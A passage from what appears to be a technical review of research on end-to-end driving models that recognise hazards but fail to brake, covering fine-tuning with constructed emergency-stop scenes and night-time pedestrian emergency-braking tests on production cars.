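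Recognition was part of the problem with stationary cars. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 most often wrote that it should keep its distance, which is the right response to a moving car but far too weak for a stopped one.

### How little the written reasoning matters

An Alpamayo model has a language network, which processes the images and writes the sentence, and an action network, which generates the plan. The action network uses the internal representations of both the images and the sentence, so the sentence can influence the plan without determining it.

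Theodoridis and colleagues measured this influence by swapping sentences between the two versions of each scene. Giving a model a sentence about a hazard with the original, empty images made its plans only slightly safer. Adding the object to the images helped much more. When the object was visible, the sentence written for it led to safer plans than the sentence from the empty scene.

They then replaced the sentence with an order to come to a full stop immediately. This raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half of its plans still led to a collision. With Alpamayo 2, none of the replacement sentences changed the share by more than 2.6 points.

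In a further test on 300 unedited scenes, the sentence was hidden from the action network altogether. This moved the plans by an average of 0.89 m for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.55 m for Alpamayo 2. Changing only the random starting point moved both models' plans by almost 0.7 m, so hiding the sentence had about as much effect as random variation.

Other models show a similar weakness. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed the reasoning of four models while leaving the images alone. A plan may shift a little whenever the wording changes, so they compared each rewrite with a paraphrase:

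effect of meaning = change in plan after a rewrite − change in plan after a paraphrase

The effect of each change to the reasoning text was compared with how far the plan moved when the camera images were blanked out. Changing the meaning of the reasoning affected Alpamayo 1.5 the most, but its plan still moved only 14% to 19% as far as it did when the images were blanked out. AutoVLA and Orion responded more to whether there was any text than to its meaning. Deleting the reasoning or replacing it with dots had an average effect of 16%, compared with 3% for changing its meaning.

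Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction given in each model's reasoning with the direction of its plan. The two matched in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5, no better than a coin toss. The researchers judged direction by where the plan ended, so a small move to the left on a right-hand bend could count as a contradiction. This may exaggerate Alpamayo's errors, since its reasoning often describes small sideways moves.

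When the researchers removed an object that the model's reasoning had mentioned, the new reasoning never mentioned it, but the plan did not always match that reasoning. A correct explanation is therefore weak evidence that the car will act on it.

### Where recognition fails to reach the plan

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) traced the fault inside Alpamayo 1.5. They considered three possible causes: the network does not represent the hazard, the part that generates the plan cannot produce a stop, or the network's representation of the hazard has too little influence on the plan.

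Researchers used Fail2Drive's scenarios in the CARLA simulator to create pairs of scenes, one with a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 m ahead and one without. At the first six sites, 58.1% of the plans entered the area occupied by the obstacle. At six other sites, 65.0% did.

To find out whether the network represented the obstacle, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its internal visual representation. In 99.8% of comparisons, the classifier gave a higher score to a scene with an obstacle than to one without. The representation clearly contained this information, yet for every scene with an obstacle at 8 to 12 m, the network produced plans that entered the obstacle's area. However, the classifier only had to detect an additional object, so its success does not prove that the network represented the object as a reason to stop.

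Most plans at 8 m braked almost to a standstill, but too late. A model that recognises a hazard therefore often does respond, but too weakly or too slowly.

Cercola and colleagues next tested whether the model could produce a suitable stop. Alpamayo generates a plan by starting from random noise and refining it in small steps. At each step, the researchers added a correction:

next version = current version + model's own step − correction for passing the stopping point

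The correction grows with the distance by which the plan overshoots. When given the obstacle's exact position, it reduced the share of plans entering the obstacle's area from 58.1% to 14.5% at the first sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the others. The network itself was unchanged, so its plan generator can produce a stop. However, a strong enough correction might push almost any plan towards a stop, which weakens this evidence.

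A recognised hazard may have little influence on the model's plan. In 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance correlated at 0.65 with the car's speed but only 0.01 with the distance to the object. However, most of these objects were cars parked at the kerb, and no braking was necessary, so a good driver's plans might also correlate little with their distance.

In a more telling experiment, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead from lengthwise to sideways, so that it more obviously blocked the lane. The share of reasoning texts with an instruction to stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance grew by 0.41 m.

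Removing the car's past motion from the input changed the planned progress along the road about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Any sensible plan depends on the current speed, so a large effect is normal. But the images had worryingly little influence on speed, and much more on steering.

### The same failure in closed loop

Cercola and colleagues then let Alpamayo 1.5 replan repeatedly in reconstructions of real drives. In one test, they placed a stationary car 40 m ahead. The model had driven 18 scenes without a front collision, but 13 of them now ended in one. At the important moments, braking at only 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have been enough to stop.

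In the second test, the researchers made a vehicle already in the recording stop. Alpamayo 1.5 had to brake to avoid it in 24 scenes. The model slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the vehicle in 13 of them. There were no such collisions when the vehicle drove on as recorded. This model's weak reactions in open-loop tests were therefore not just an effect of scoring one plan at a time.

Collisions fell from 13 to none when the correction was switched on and given the exact stopping point. A car on the road would have to detect when to apply the correction. A version that estimated the obstacle's presence and distance from the model's own representation worked well at new CARLA sites, where only 11.7% of plans entered the obstacle's area. It failed in the reconstructed drives, where the images look different.

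After retraining on those images, the model could tell a vehicle from an empty road more easily than a stopped vehicle from a moving one. Alpamayo's written reasoning contains a similar mistake. Recognition and action are therefore hard to separate completely, because a model that recognises a car but not that it has stopped lacks the information it needs to decide to brake.

A smaller test on another model, Senna, gave a similar result. Senna chose to slow or stop in 12% of cases both with and without a hazard, although its output often mentioned the stopped vehicle. Changing the speed in its input did change how often it braked.

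### Higher driving scores and weaker reactions

Standard training may weaken a model's reactions. Theodoridis and colleagues compared versions of ReCogDrive and SimWAM saved after each training stage. The first stage adapts ReCogDrive's language network to driving. In the imitation stage, both models learn to copy human paths. Reinforcement learning then rewards plans that do well on NAVSIM's standard score, which combines safety, progress and comfort.

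| Model and stage | Standard score | ΔP, crossing pedestrian | ΔP, standing pedestrian | ΔP, stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, language network | 84.1 | +2.4 | +5.0 | +10.4 |
| ReCogDrive, imitation | 86.5 | +0.9 | +1.4 | +4.9 |
| ReCogDrive, reinforcement learning | 90.8 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +3.3 |
| SimWAM, imitation | 90.3 | +0.5 | +2.1 | +6.1 |
| SimWAM, reinforcement learning | 91.9 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +4.1 |

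The standard score rose at every stage, while ΔP fell for every object. The score's safety component did not prevent this fall, probably because so few scenes contain an imminent hazard.

The figures cover only speeds below 20 km/h and a look-ahead time of 2 s, because ΔP was close to zero at higher speeds for every version. ReCogDrive's largest fall also came when its developers replaced the part that generates the plan, so the training data may not be the only cause.

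### Recorded dangers nearly always end safely

Human drivers usually brake long before a collision is imminent. In nuScenes, Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of frames in which a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed. By the time an obstacle is close, the recorded car has normally already slowed down, so a model can copy the driver quite accurately by continuing at roughly the current speed.

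A model may even wrongly learn from its training data that a high speed means there is no need to brake. If a recorded car is still travelling at 40 km/h with another vehicle 10 m ahead, there is usually a good reason, such as the other vehicle moving at the same speed. Learning this association would explain why Alpamayo 1.5 relies so heavily on past motion, and why models predict that stationary cars will drive on. It is also similar to the likely cause of TransFuser++'s night-time collision, in which the car was moving faster than it ever had at that point in the training data.

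*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a related problem in world models, here meaning networks that generate video of what would happen if the car followed a given path. The ordinary driving data used to train them include dangerous situations almost only when they end safely, which the paper calls survivorship bias.

The researchers tested two existing world models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam videos of 100 real accidents. Each model received the scene shortly before the collision and the path the car took, but no information about how other road users would move. People then judged whether the generated videos showed a collision.

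Starting half a second before the real collision, Vista's videos showed a collision in 9% of cases and GEM's in 12%. In most of the others, the car did not follow the trajectory it had been given, often because it slowed or stopped, or the gap to the other road user stopped shrinking. In some videos, the other road user vanished.

The researchers then trained what they call a neutral world model on roughly equal amounts of ordinary driving and accident video. Other road users often occupy only a small part of the image, so errors there count for more during training:

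weight of an error = 1 + extra weight near other road users

This model's videos showed a collision in 86% of the same accident scenes. Its training included other videos from the same accident dataset, whereas Vista and GEM learned mainly from routine driving, so familiarity with dashcam footage may explain part of the difference. But it rarely added a crash to ordinary driving, producing false collisions in 8% of 50 ordinary clips from the accident dataset and at most 1% of 100 nuScenes clips.

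Even a 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for a system that braked on every predicted collision. If the system made one independent prediction per second, the car would brake needlessly about every 100 seconds.

These tests concern predicted video, and none measures whether survivorship bias weakens the braking of models such as Alpamayo. A direct test would add dangerous situations to a driving model's training, as Theodoridis and colleagues do when they fine-tune ReCogDrive.

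### Using predicted collisions to choose an action

A program can use a world model to choose a path by generating a video of each option and scoring it for safety, progress and comfort. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* reports a test of this on 200 NAVSIM scenes in which two driving models disagreed and only one had a successful plan. Choosing between the plans with Vista gave an average driving score of 0.637 out of 1, and choosing with the neutral world model gave 0.783. Always choosing the better plan would have given 0.959.

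The researchers also recorded six trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. The dummy crossed in plain view or from behind a parked car, in dry and snowy conditions. A safety operator drove the van at low speed. The program later chose whether to continue or brake at ten moments in each trial.

| World model | Correct before the crossing | Correct once the dummy had entered the path |
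|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| Neutral world model | 90% | 100% |

The neutral world model made three errors, and in each it chose to brake just before the dummy began to cross. Vista's errors were more dangerous because it chose to continue towards a dummy already in the van's path. In one of Vista's videos, the dummy stayed at about the same distance although the van kept moving.

Six trials with one dummy are too few to estimate reliability, and choosing between two given paths is much easier than driving. The neutral world model was not trained on footage from the van, so its correct choices are a small example of transfer to a new camera and a new kind of object. It could not have controlled the van, because it takes about 23 seconds to generate one video. In that time, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 320 m.

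## Teaching a model to brake from constructed examples

Recorded driving contains very few emergency stops, so developers who want a model to learn from them have to construct examples. Theodoridis and colleagues did this for ReCogDrive, one of the models that hardly reacted to obstacles in their tests. They started from the version trained only to imitate human drivers.

### Why trial and error rarely finds a safe stop

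Reinforcement learning looks like the natural choice because nobody has to write down the correct plan. A program only has to score the plans that the model generates. In the method ReCogDrive's developers used, the model generates a group of plans for each scene, and training makes each plan more or less likely according to its weight:

weight = (plan's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

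If every plan drives into the pedestrian and gets the same reward, no plan scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from the scene.

Theodoridis and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 300 edited scenes with an obstacle 1.5 or 2 s ahead. With eight plans per group, as in ReCogDrive's own training, only 12.7% of groups gave any learning signal, and a safe plan earned an above-average reward in only one of the 300 scenes. With 32 plans per group, 26.3% of groups gave a signal, and a safe plan earned an above-average reward in four scenes (1.3%). The scenes with a stationary car gave no signal.

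The reward was also part of the problem. It comes from simulating the car following the plan, and the simulated car sometimes did not hit the pedestrian even though the plan led straight into them. In those cases, training would have reinforced an unsafe plan.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), explains that the same limit applies to driving models in general. Reinforcement learning cannot improve a manoeuvre that the model never tries. Generating several plans while driving and choosing the best one doesn't help either if all of them are bad.

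### Constructing the missing stops

Theodoridis and colleagues therefore constructed the correct plans and trained the model to copy them. They took 1,957 scenes from NAVSIM's training recordings and inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car, each at two of the four look-ahead times. This gave 1,957 × 3 × 2 = 11,742 hazardous samples.

The target plan keeps to the recorded path and changes only the speed. The car brakes at once and aims to stop 1 m before the obstacle:

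a = min{v² ÷ (2Δs), 8 m/s²}

Here v is the initial speed and Δs is the distance along the path to the stopping point.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and the object is 10 m ahead. Δs is 9 m and the target deceleration is 100 ÷ 18 = 5.6 m/s², which is firm but well within a car's ability. If the object is only 5 m ahead, Δs is 4 m and stopping within that distance would take 12.5 m/s², so the cap of 8 m/s² applies. The car then reaches the object at √(10² − 2 × 8 × 5) = 4.5 m/s, or about 16 km/h. The researchers kept such samples because they still teach the model to slow down as much as possible.

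The formula leaves out the delay before the brakes take effect. With a delay of 0.5 s, a car at 10 m/s would cover 5 of the 10 m before it began to slow, which turns the first example into the second. A real car following these plans could therefore stop too late unless other software compensated for the delay.

If every inserted object required braking, the model could learn to brake at signs of image editing. The researchers therefore added 11,742 harmless samples, in which the same objects, standing or moving, are about 4 m to the side and stay at least 1 m clear of the car. The training target for these samples is the recorded drive. Each pass through the data also included 11,742 unedited scenes, so hazardous, harmless and ordinary samples each made up a third.

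Training updated only the action head, the part of ReCogDrive that generates the plan, and left the network that interprets the image unchanged. It took 276 steps over three passes through the data, and the researchers did not tune the settings.

### Braking for familiar objects, animals and real cars

The table compares the model before and after this fine-tuning. ΔP is again the increase in the percentage of safe plans when the model can see the object. The first three rows are averages over all four look-ahead times.

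| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted pedestrians and cars | ΔP | +0.5 | +41.4 |
| Inserted animals | ΔP | +0.1 | +28.1 |
| Real stationary cars | Safe plans | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary driving | Standard score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

These are large improvements for such short training, but more than half of the plans for inserted pedestrians and cars were probably still unsafe, since almost none are safe when the model can't see the object. Few of these failures were due to the limits of braking. Full braking could not have prevented a collision in about 22% of the scenes at a look-ahead time of 0.5 s, but it could have in every scene at longer times, so less than 6% of all cases were unavoidable.

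The model did not achieve this by braking everywhere. In the same scenes without the inserted object, the new version's planned distance was at least 20% shorter than the old one's in only 0.9% of cases, and it never braked harder than 4.5 m/s². At 20 km/h, steady braking at about 0.6 m/s² shortens the distance covered in a four-second plan by 20%, so some of these cases may involve only mild braking. The standard score fell slightly, mainly because the car made less progress.

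To test the model on animals, the researchers placed a camel, horse, cow, roe deer or sheep side-on in the lane in 291 scenes. The fine-tuning data contained no animals, although the underlying network had almost certainly learned about them from earlier pictures and text. When the car still hit the animal, seeing it had reduced the speed at contact by an average of 8.7 km/h, compared with 0.2 km/h before fine-tuning. This is good evidence that braking learned with people and cars can transfer to other objects.

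The test remains narrow. All the animals stand still, so the model never has to predict where a running animal will be when the car arrives. They all have four legs and a similar shape, and none resembles a pushcart. The same software drew the animals and the training objects, so the model could have learned to brake for anything in its path that looks edited. The harmless samples don't rule this out, because they only taught it to ignore edited objects beside its path.

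The difference between +41.4 and +28.1 also does not isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. A camel standing side-on is 3.2 m long and blocks much more of the lane than a pedestrian, so a small change of course is less likely to avoid it.

The test with real cars used unedited images, which rules out signs of editing as the cue for braking. In that test, the average speed at contact fell from 21.4 to 14.3 km/h. But the training objects included stationary cars, so the result shows transfer from edited to real images, not to a new kind of object. No test used unedited images of animals.

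Because ReCogDrive receives only one image, the fine-tuned model might also brake for moving cars. Its nearly unchanged score in ordinary traffic suggests this is not a common problem.

Theodoridis and colleagues do not split any of these results by day and night. If the unchanged image network did not detect a dimly lit animal, fine-tuning the action head would probably help little, because it would receive no information about the animal.

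### Training where the model fails

In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) construct a harder situation, in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle. The "flywheel" is a repeating cycle in which they train the model on constructed scenarios, measure where it still fails, and construct more scenarios like the ones it failed.

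The researchers reconstructed 140 scenes from nuScenes in three dimensions, so that a program could render the view from positions the recording car never occupied. They then inserted a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. They used 100 scenes for training, 20 for choosing between model versions, and 20 only for the final test.

A rule-based expert demonstrates the correct driving. It slows to 4 m/s (14 km/h) before it reaches the parked vehicle. When the pedestrian appears, it continues for a reaction time of 0.5 s and then brakes to stop 1 m short. If the pedestrian appears at a time to collision of d seconds, the car is 4d metres away, covers 2 m during the reaction time and keeps 1 m in reserve. The deceleration it needs is

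a = 4² ÷ (2 × (4d − 3)) = 8 ÷ (4d − 3)

The scenarios use values of d from 1.1 to 2 s, which call for between 5.7 and 1.6 m/s².

After each round, the researchers measure the failure rate in four ranges of d and divide the next scenarios between them:

share for a range = max(its failure rate, 0.05) ÷ sum of these values over all four ranges

If the ranges had failure rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, they would receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the new scenarios. The first round added 500 scenarios, and each later round added 400.

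Four-fifths of the training samples were ordinary recordings, which helped preserve the models' existing abilities. ReCogDrive's error on ordinary driving rose by 5% with these recordings in the training set and by 41% without them.

Over five rounds, AutoVLA's share of collision-free plans around the time the pedestrian appeared rose from 0.261 to 0.579, and ReCogDrive's rose from 0.390 to 0.765. The feedback accounted for only a small part of these gains. With the same amount of training, ReCogDrive reached 0.691 when every range received an equal number of scenarios, 0.723 when the shares stayed fixed after the first round, and 0.751 when they changed every round.

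Matching the examples to a model's weaknesses can matter more than this comparison suggests. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, generated dangerous scenes to expose the failures of one model at a time. Fine-tuning each model on its own scenes reduced closed-loop collision rates from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. Fine-tuning DiffusionDrive on SparseDrive's scenes reduced its rate by 6.7 percentage points instead of 18.3.

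*RiskStage* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence of transfer. Fine-tuning on the hazards it generated generally lowered the collision rates of three driving models in scenes generated by two other methods. But all these scenes were synthetic, and the tests scored plans over only three seconds.

### Slowing early and reacting late

The collision-free rate combines two kinds of behaviour, which Luo and colleagues also measured separately. All figures below are shares of the relevant plans.

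| Behaviour | AutoVLA, before → after | ReCogDrive, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids a collision | 0.261 → 0.579 | 0.390 → 0.765 |
| Slows before the pedestrian is visible | 0.100 → 0.575 | 0.297 → 0.631 |
| Brakes more because the pedestrian is visible | 0.090 → 0.115 | 0.045 → 0.185 |

Most of the improvement came from slowing down for the parked vehicle. This is sensible, since a slower car has more time to react and needs less road to stop. But it depends on an early clue, and there may be none when a goat crosses an open road.

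The last row may understate the models' reactions because it compares plans at the first moment any of three cameras shows the pedestrian. A reaction a few tenths of a second later would not count, and ReCogDrive, which receives only the front camera's image, may not yet see the pedestrian at that moment. Still, a plan had to be only 1 m shorter than the plan without the pedestrian to count as a reaction, and more than four-fifths of ReCogDrive's plans did not meet this condition after training.

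### Harmless control scenes

Each scenario has a control version with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When Luo and colleagues removed these control versions from ReCogDrive's training, its collision-free rate rose from 0.751 to 0.944.

Trained without control scenes, the model learned to brake whether or not anyone was there, which did not make its driving safer. In the test's control scenes, it planned to cover only 22% of the expert's distance, compared with 67% when its training included control scenes. The share of plans that braked more because of the pedestrian fell from 0.165 to 0.035. The model would still have ranked best in a test without control scenes.

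LAW, a planner without a language model, shows the same effect more strongly. Before the extra training, 96.7% of its plans were collision-free, but it avoided the pedestrian by barely moving. In the control scenes, it planned to cover only 11% of the expert's distance.

The rate of unnecessary braking barely revealed the problem. The version of ReCogDrive trained without control scenes had a rate of only 0.050, half the limit the researchers set when choosing model versions. A plan counts as unnecessary braking only if it starts more than 1 m/s slower than the expert, which has itself just slowed to 4 m/s.

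The rates after full training are low, at 0.013 for AutoVLA and 0.001 for ReCogDrive, but for the same reason the models may still slow down without need quite often when judged against a driver who passes the parked vehicle at normal speed. Over the five rounds, ReCogDrive's progress in the control scenes fell from 88% to 73% of the expert's distance.

### From single plans to a moving van

Better plans did not always lead to better driving. In 163 closed-loop simulations, a passage counted as safe if the car got past the pedestrian's crossing point without a collision or another serious error.

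| Model | Training | Pedestrian collisions | Safe passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Original | 35.6% | 59.5% |
| AutoVLA | Open-loop | 74.9% | 22.7% |
| AutoVLA | Open-loop, then closed-loop | 12.3% | 78.5% |
| ReCogDrive | Original | 43.6% | 15.3% |
| ReCogDrive | Open-loop | 9.8% | 42.9% |
| ReCogDrive | Open-loop, then closed-loop | 4.9% | 85.9% |

AutoVLA's collision rate doubled after training that improved its plans. Luo and colleagues corrected this by letting the model drive in the simulator while the expert supplied the right plan from every position the model reached. The training data then included situations the expert would never have got into by itself, such as approaching the pedestrian too fast.

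*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) also found that open-loop gains need not bring equal gains in safety. Fine-tuning on its constructed scenes reduced SparseDrive's closed-loop collision rate from 52.7% to 28.2%, but the benefit differed between the two models tested. The version of ReCogDrive that learned from edited NAVSIM scenes has only open-loop results, so its improvement might also shrink or disappear when it drives.

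Luo and colleagues then installed ReCogDrive in a full-size van, without further training on real footage. In an empty car park, they pulled a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board from behind a parked vehicle. A trial counted as a safe passage if the safety driver did not have to brake.

| Version of ReCogDrive | Safe passages | Speed when the dummy appeared | Time left to the crossing point | Further slowing |
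|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 5 | 4.0 m/s | 1.9 s | 1.0 m/s |
| Open-loop training | 4 of 5 | 2.9 m/s | 3.6 s | 1.7 m/s |
| Open-loop, then closed-loop training | 2 of 5 | 4.4 m/s | 1.9 s | 0.8 m/s |

Speeds and times are medians. Five trials per version are too few for firm conclusions, but the open-loop version seems to have succeeded because it was already driving more slowly when the dummy appeared, which left almost twice as much time. No version brought the van to a full stop, so in the successful trials the dummy must have cleared the path before the van arrived. The trials are therefore better evidence of cautious driving than of emergency braking.

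The version with the best simulation results did worse in the van than the one with open-loop training alone. Luo and colleagues suspect that the simulator is responsible, because it carried out only the first half second of each plan before a new one was generated. Training may have improved that part without improving the rest. In the van, ReCogDrive took about 0.8 s to produce a plan, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 11 m, so the later part probably mattered more.

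Luo and colleagues group the models' failures by time to collision, not by lighting, and report no separate night-time results for the simulator or the van. So it is unknown whether the models would slow as reliably for a barely visible parked vehicle.

### Endless situations, few behaviours

Theodoridis and colleagues interpret their results as support for teaching a model a few actions directly instead of trying to cover every situation. The strongest evidence is that the fine-tuned action head braked for animals even though the image network never changed. The information the action head received must therefore already have distinguished a blocked lane from a clear one, at least in many scenes.

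Cercola and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, since Alpamayo 1.5 could plan a stop without retraining once it received the obstacle's position. Deciding when to stop was harder. A detector that used the model's visual representation recognised 71% of the cases that required a stop but also triggered in 11% of ordinary ones. Adding the model's written reasoning raised detection to 87% and false alarms to 18%. Training therefore needs harmless examples as much as hazardous ones, because the model also has to learn when to brake.

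A second experiment by Luo and colleagues shows that a behaviour can remain closely tied to the situation in which a model learned it. They tested whether the models would stop at stop signs after the pedestrian training. ReCogDrive's success rate rose from 0% before that training to 0.3% after it, and AutoVLA's rose from 10% to 21.5%. Four rounds of training on stop signs raised the original models' rates to 66.7% and 89.7%, respectively, but the same number of rounds raised the rates of the models with pedestrian training to only 35.8% and 59.9%.

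This comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the idea. Stopping at a stop sign means obeying a rule rather than avoiding an obstacle, and the test required a full stop within 5 m of the correct position, whereas the pedestrian training had mostly taught the models to slow down. The test also included only ten independent approaches to a junction. Still, the result suggests that "braking" is too broad to teach as a single skill, and that developers may have to teach each important reason for braking separately.

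Constructed examples can also fail to teach a model to brake. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) added pairs of better and worse plans to a model's training to reduce its collisions in scenarios that required deceleration. The collision rate was 53.5% without these pairs, 54.8% with 162 of them and 51.1% with 500. Training on pairs teaches a model to prefer one plan over another instead of copying a target, which may partly explain why these results differ from ReCogDrive's.

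A model also needs to steer around obstacles, which was harder than braking for models in the Fail2Drive tests. The target plans for ReCogDrive cannot teach this because they always follow the recorded path. The case for teaching a few behaviours is therefore strongest for a stationary object that blocks the lane in plain view. Researchers could test whether it also holds in darkness by fine-tuning a model on daytime scenes only, then comparing how it brakes for the same animals by day and at night.

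## Night-time tests and crashes of real vehicles

Testers have sent the same dummy across a closed track by day and at night to measure whether production cars brake for it. This tests emergency braking more directly than scoring a model's plans does. But carmakers rarely disclose what data they trained their systems on, or how much of the braking decision depends on a learned model. If a car stops for a pedestrian at night, its system may have been trained on thousands of night-time pedestrians, so the results measure how well it brakes but not whether it generalised from daytime training.

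### Night tests since 2019

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, tested four cars in 2019 and called their pedestrian braking completely ineffective at night. In daylight, the cars hit an adult dummy every time they turned right into its path. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) also gives a collision rate of 80% when a car travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h) approached two adult dummies standing alongside the road.

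AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeated the night test with newer versions of the same four models. The car approaches at 40 km/h on a dry, unlit track with dipped headlights. An adult dummy on a robotic platform crosses at 5 km/h, timed so that the middle of the bumper hits it unless the car slows. When the collision warning sounds, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second but doesn't brake or steer.

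The table shows how often each car avoided the dummy. The last three columns are from 2025.

| Car | Night, 2019 | Day | Night | Night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
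| All | 0 of 16 | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The improvement from 0% to 60% is real, since none of the 2019 cars even gave a warning at night. But 60% is not typical of any of the four cars. The Camry behaved almost the same by day and at night, while the Accord and the Malibu avoided every collision by day but only three of ten at night.

These two cars failed at night mainly because they reacted late or not at all. By day, the Accord began emergency braking 11.2 to 11.7 m from the dummy. At night, it did so at 5.9, 8.9 and 9.9 m in three runs and never braked in the other two. Stopping from 40 km/h takes 6.3 m even at 1 g, so a collision was unavoidable when the car began braking at 5.9 m. Timing doesn't explain every result. The Malibu started braking at almost the same distance in two of its night runs, 8.8 and 8.9 m, but in one it stopped 1.2 m short, and in the other it braked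 less hard and hit the dummy at 35 km/h.

Headlight range was probably not the problem at this speed. With a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car at 40 km/h needs about 13 m to stop, and the Camry gave warnings 21 to 24 m from the dummy. But the cars had different headlights and sensors, so the Malibu's camera may not have been able to detect the dummy as early.

The Tesla's results depend partly on the test procedure. By day it gave a warning in every run but never applied emergency braking. In three runs it avoided the dummy, by 14 to 22 cm, because its electric motor slows the car when the driver releases the accelerator. In the other two it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. At night it did apply emergency braking, but less than 4 m from the dummy, which is too late to stop from 40 km/h, so it must have already slowed down. If the driver had ignored the warning, the car might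 have hit the dummy.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, introduced a night rating three years earlier. Its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) covers 23 vehicles. Four earned the top rating of "superior", seven earned "advanced", eight earned "basic" and four received no credit. In daytime tests, 19 of the 23 were rated superior or advanced.

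In the IIHS test, an adult dummy either crosses the road, with the car at 12 or 25 mph (19 or 40 km/h), or walks along the edge of the lane, with the car at 25 or 37 mph (40 or 60 km/h). The ambient light stays below 1 lux, about as bright as a full moon. The testers repeat each scenario five times with dipped headlights and again with main beam, then weight the scores by which setting a driver would probably use.

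Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in every scenario with both settings. None of the vehicles rated advanced avoided it at 60 km/h. A car needs about 26 m to stop from that speed, and dipped headlights reveal a pedestrian at 20–30 m, according to Trafiko's guide. At lower speeds, most of the advanced vehicles avoided the dummy with main beam but struggled with dipped headlights, which suggests they could recognise a pedestrian at night if there was enough light.

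Three of the 23 vehicles, all Volkswagens, used only radar. IIHS calculated their night ratings from their daytime results. All three were rated basic, so a sensor that works in the dark does not guarantee good braking.

The track tests agree with the crash research mentioned earlier, which found no benefit from pedestrian braking systems on dark roads. Overall, the systems reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The crash research dates from 2022, so it can't include the improvement that AAA measured in newer cars.

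### Pedestrians in reflective clothing

Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so a driver sees it shine in the headlights. According to *Good visibility through the dark season*, a German guide for parents from Familienportal.NRW, people become visible in the dark at 25 m in dark clothing, 40 m in light clothing and 140 m in reflective clothing. At 50 km/h, a driver has about 10 s before reaching a person in reflective clothing, compared with 1.8 s for a person in dark clothing. Reflectors on the wrists, ankles and other joints help further, because drivers quickly recognise the pattern of movement as a person walking.

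If automatic braking failed at night only because of a lack of light, reflective clothing should help it too. Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested this for IIHS with three 2023 SUVs in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing its path. The tests used four outfits and three levels of street lighting. The table shows the average reduction in speed before impact with dipped headlights, where 100% means the car avoided the dummy.

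| Car | Street lighting | Black clothing | Black with reflective jacket | Black with reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
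| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Mazda's results at 20 lux give the most informative comparison. The car slowed by 84% for a dummy in black, but did not slow at all after the researchers added 3 cm reflective strips to the dummy's limbs and joints. The strips made the dummy more conspicuous to a human driver. The car, road, lighting and dummy were the same in both cases.

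More light also didn't consistently help. The Honda slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10 lux, and the Mazda's reaction to white clothing hardly changed with the lighting. The researchers ran at most three trials per condition, and stopped after two if both gave the same clear result, so small differences between the averages in the table mean little. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the row of zeros for the strips.

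Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected the strips as separate fragments instead of a whole person. Overexposure is another possible cause, since a very bright reflection can wash out part of a camera image or make the camera darken the rest.

Two of the three cars also had radar, whereas the Forester relies on a pair of cameras. Two cameras can measure distance by comparing their images, without first identifying the object, so the Forester may have depended less on recognising a human shape. This is only a plausible guess, because the test included just one such car.

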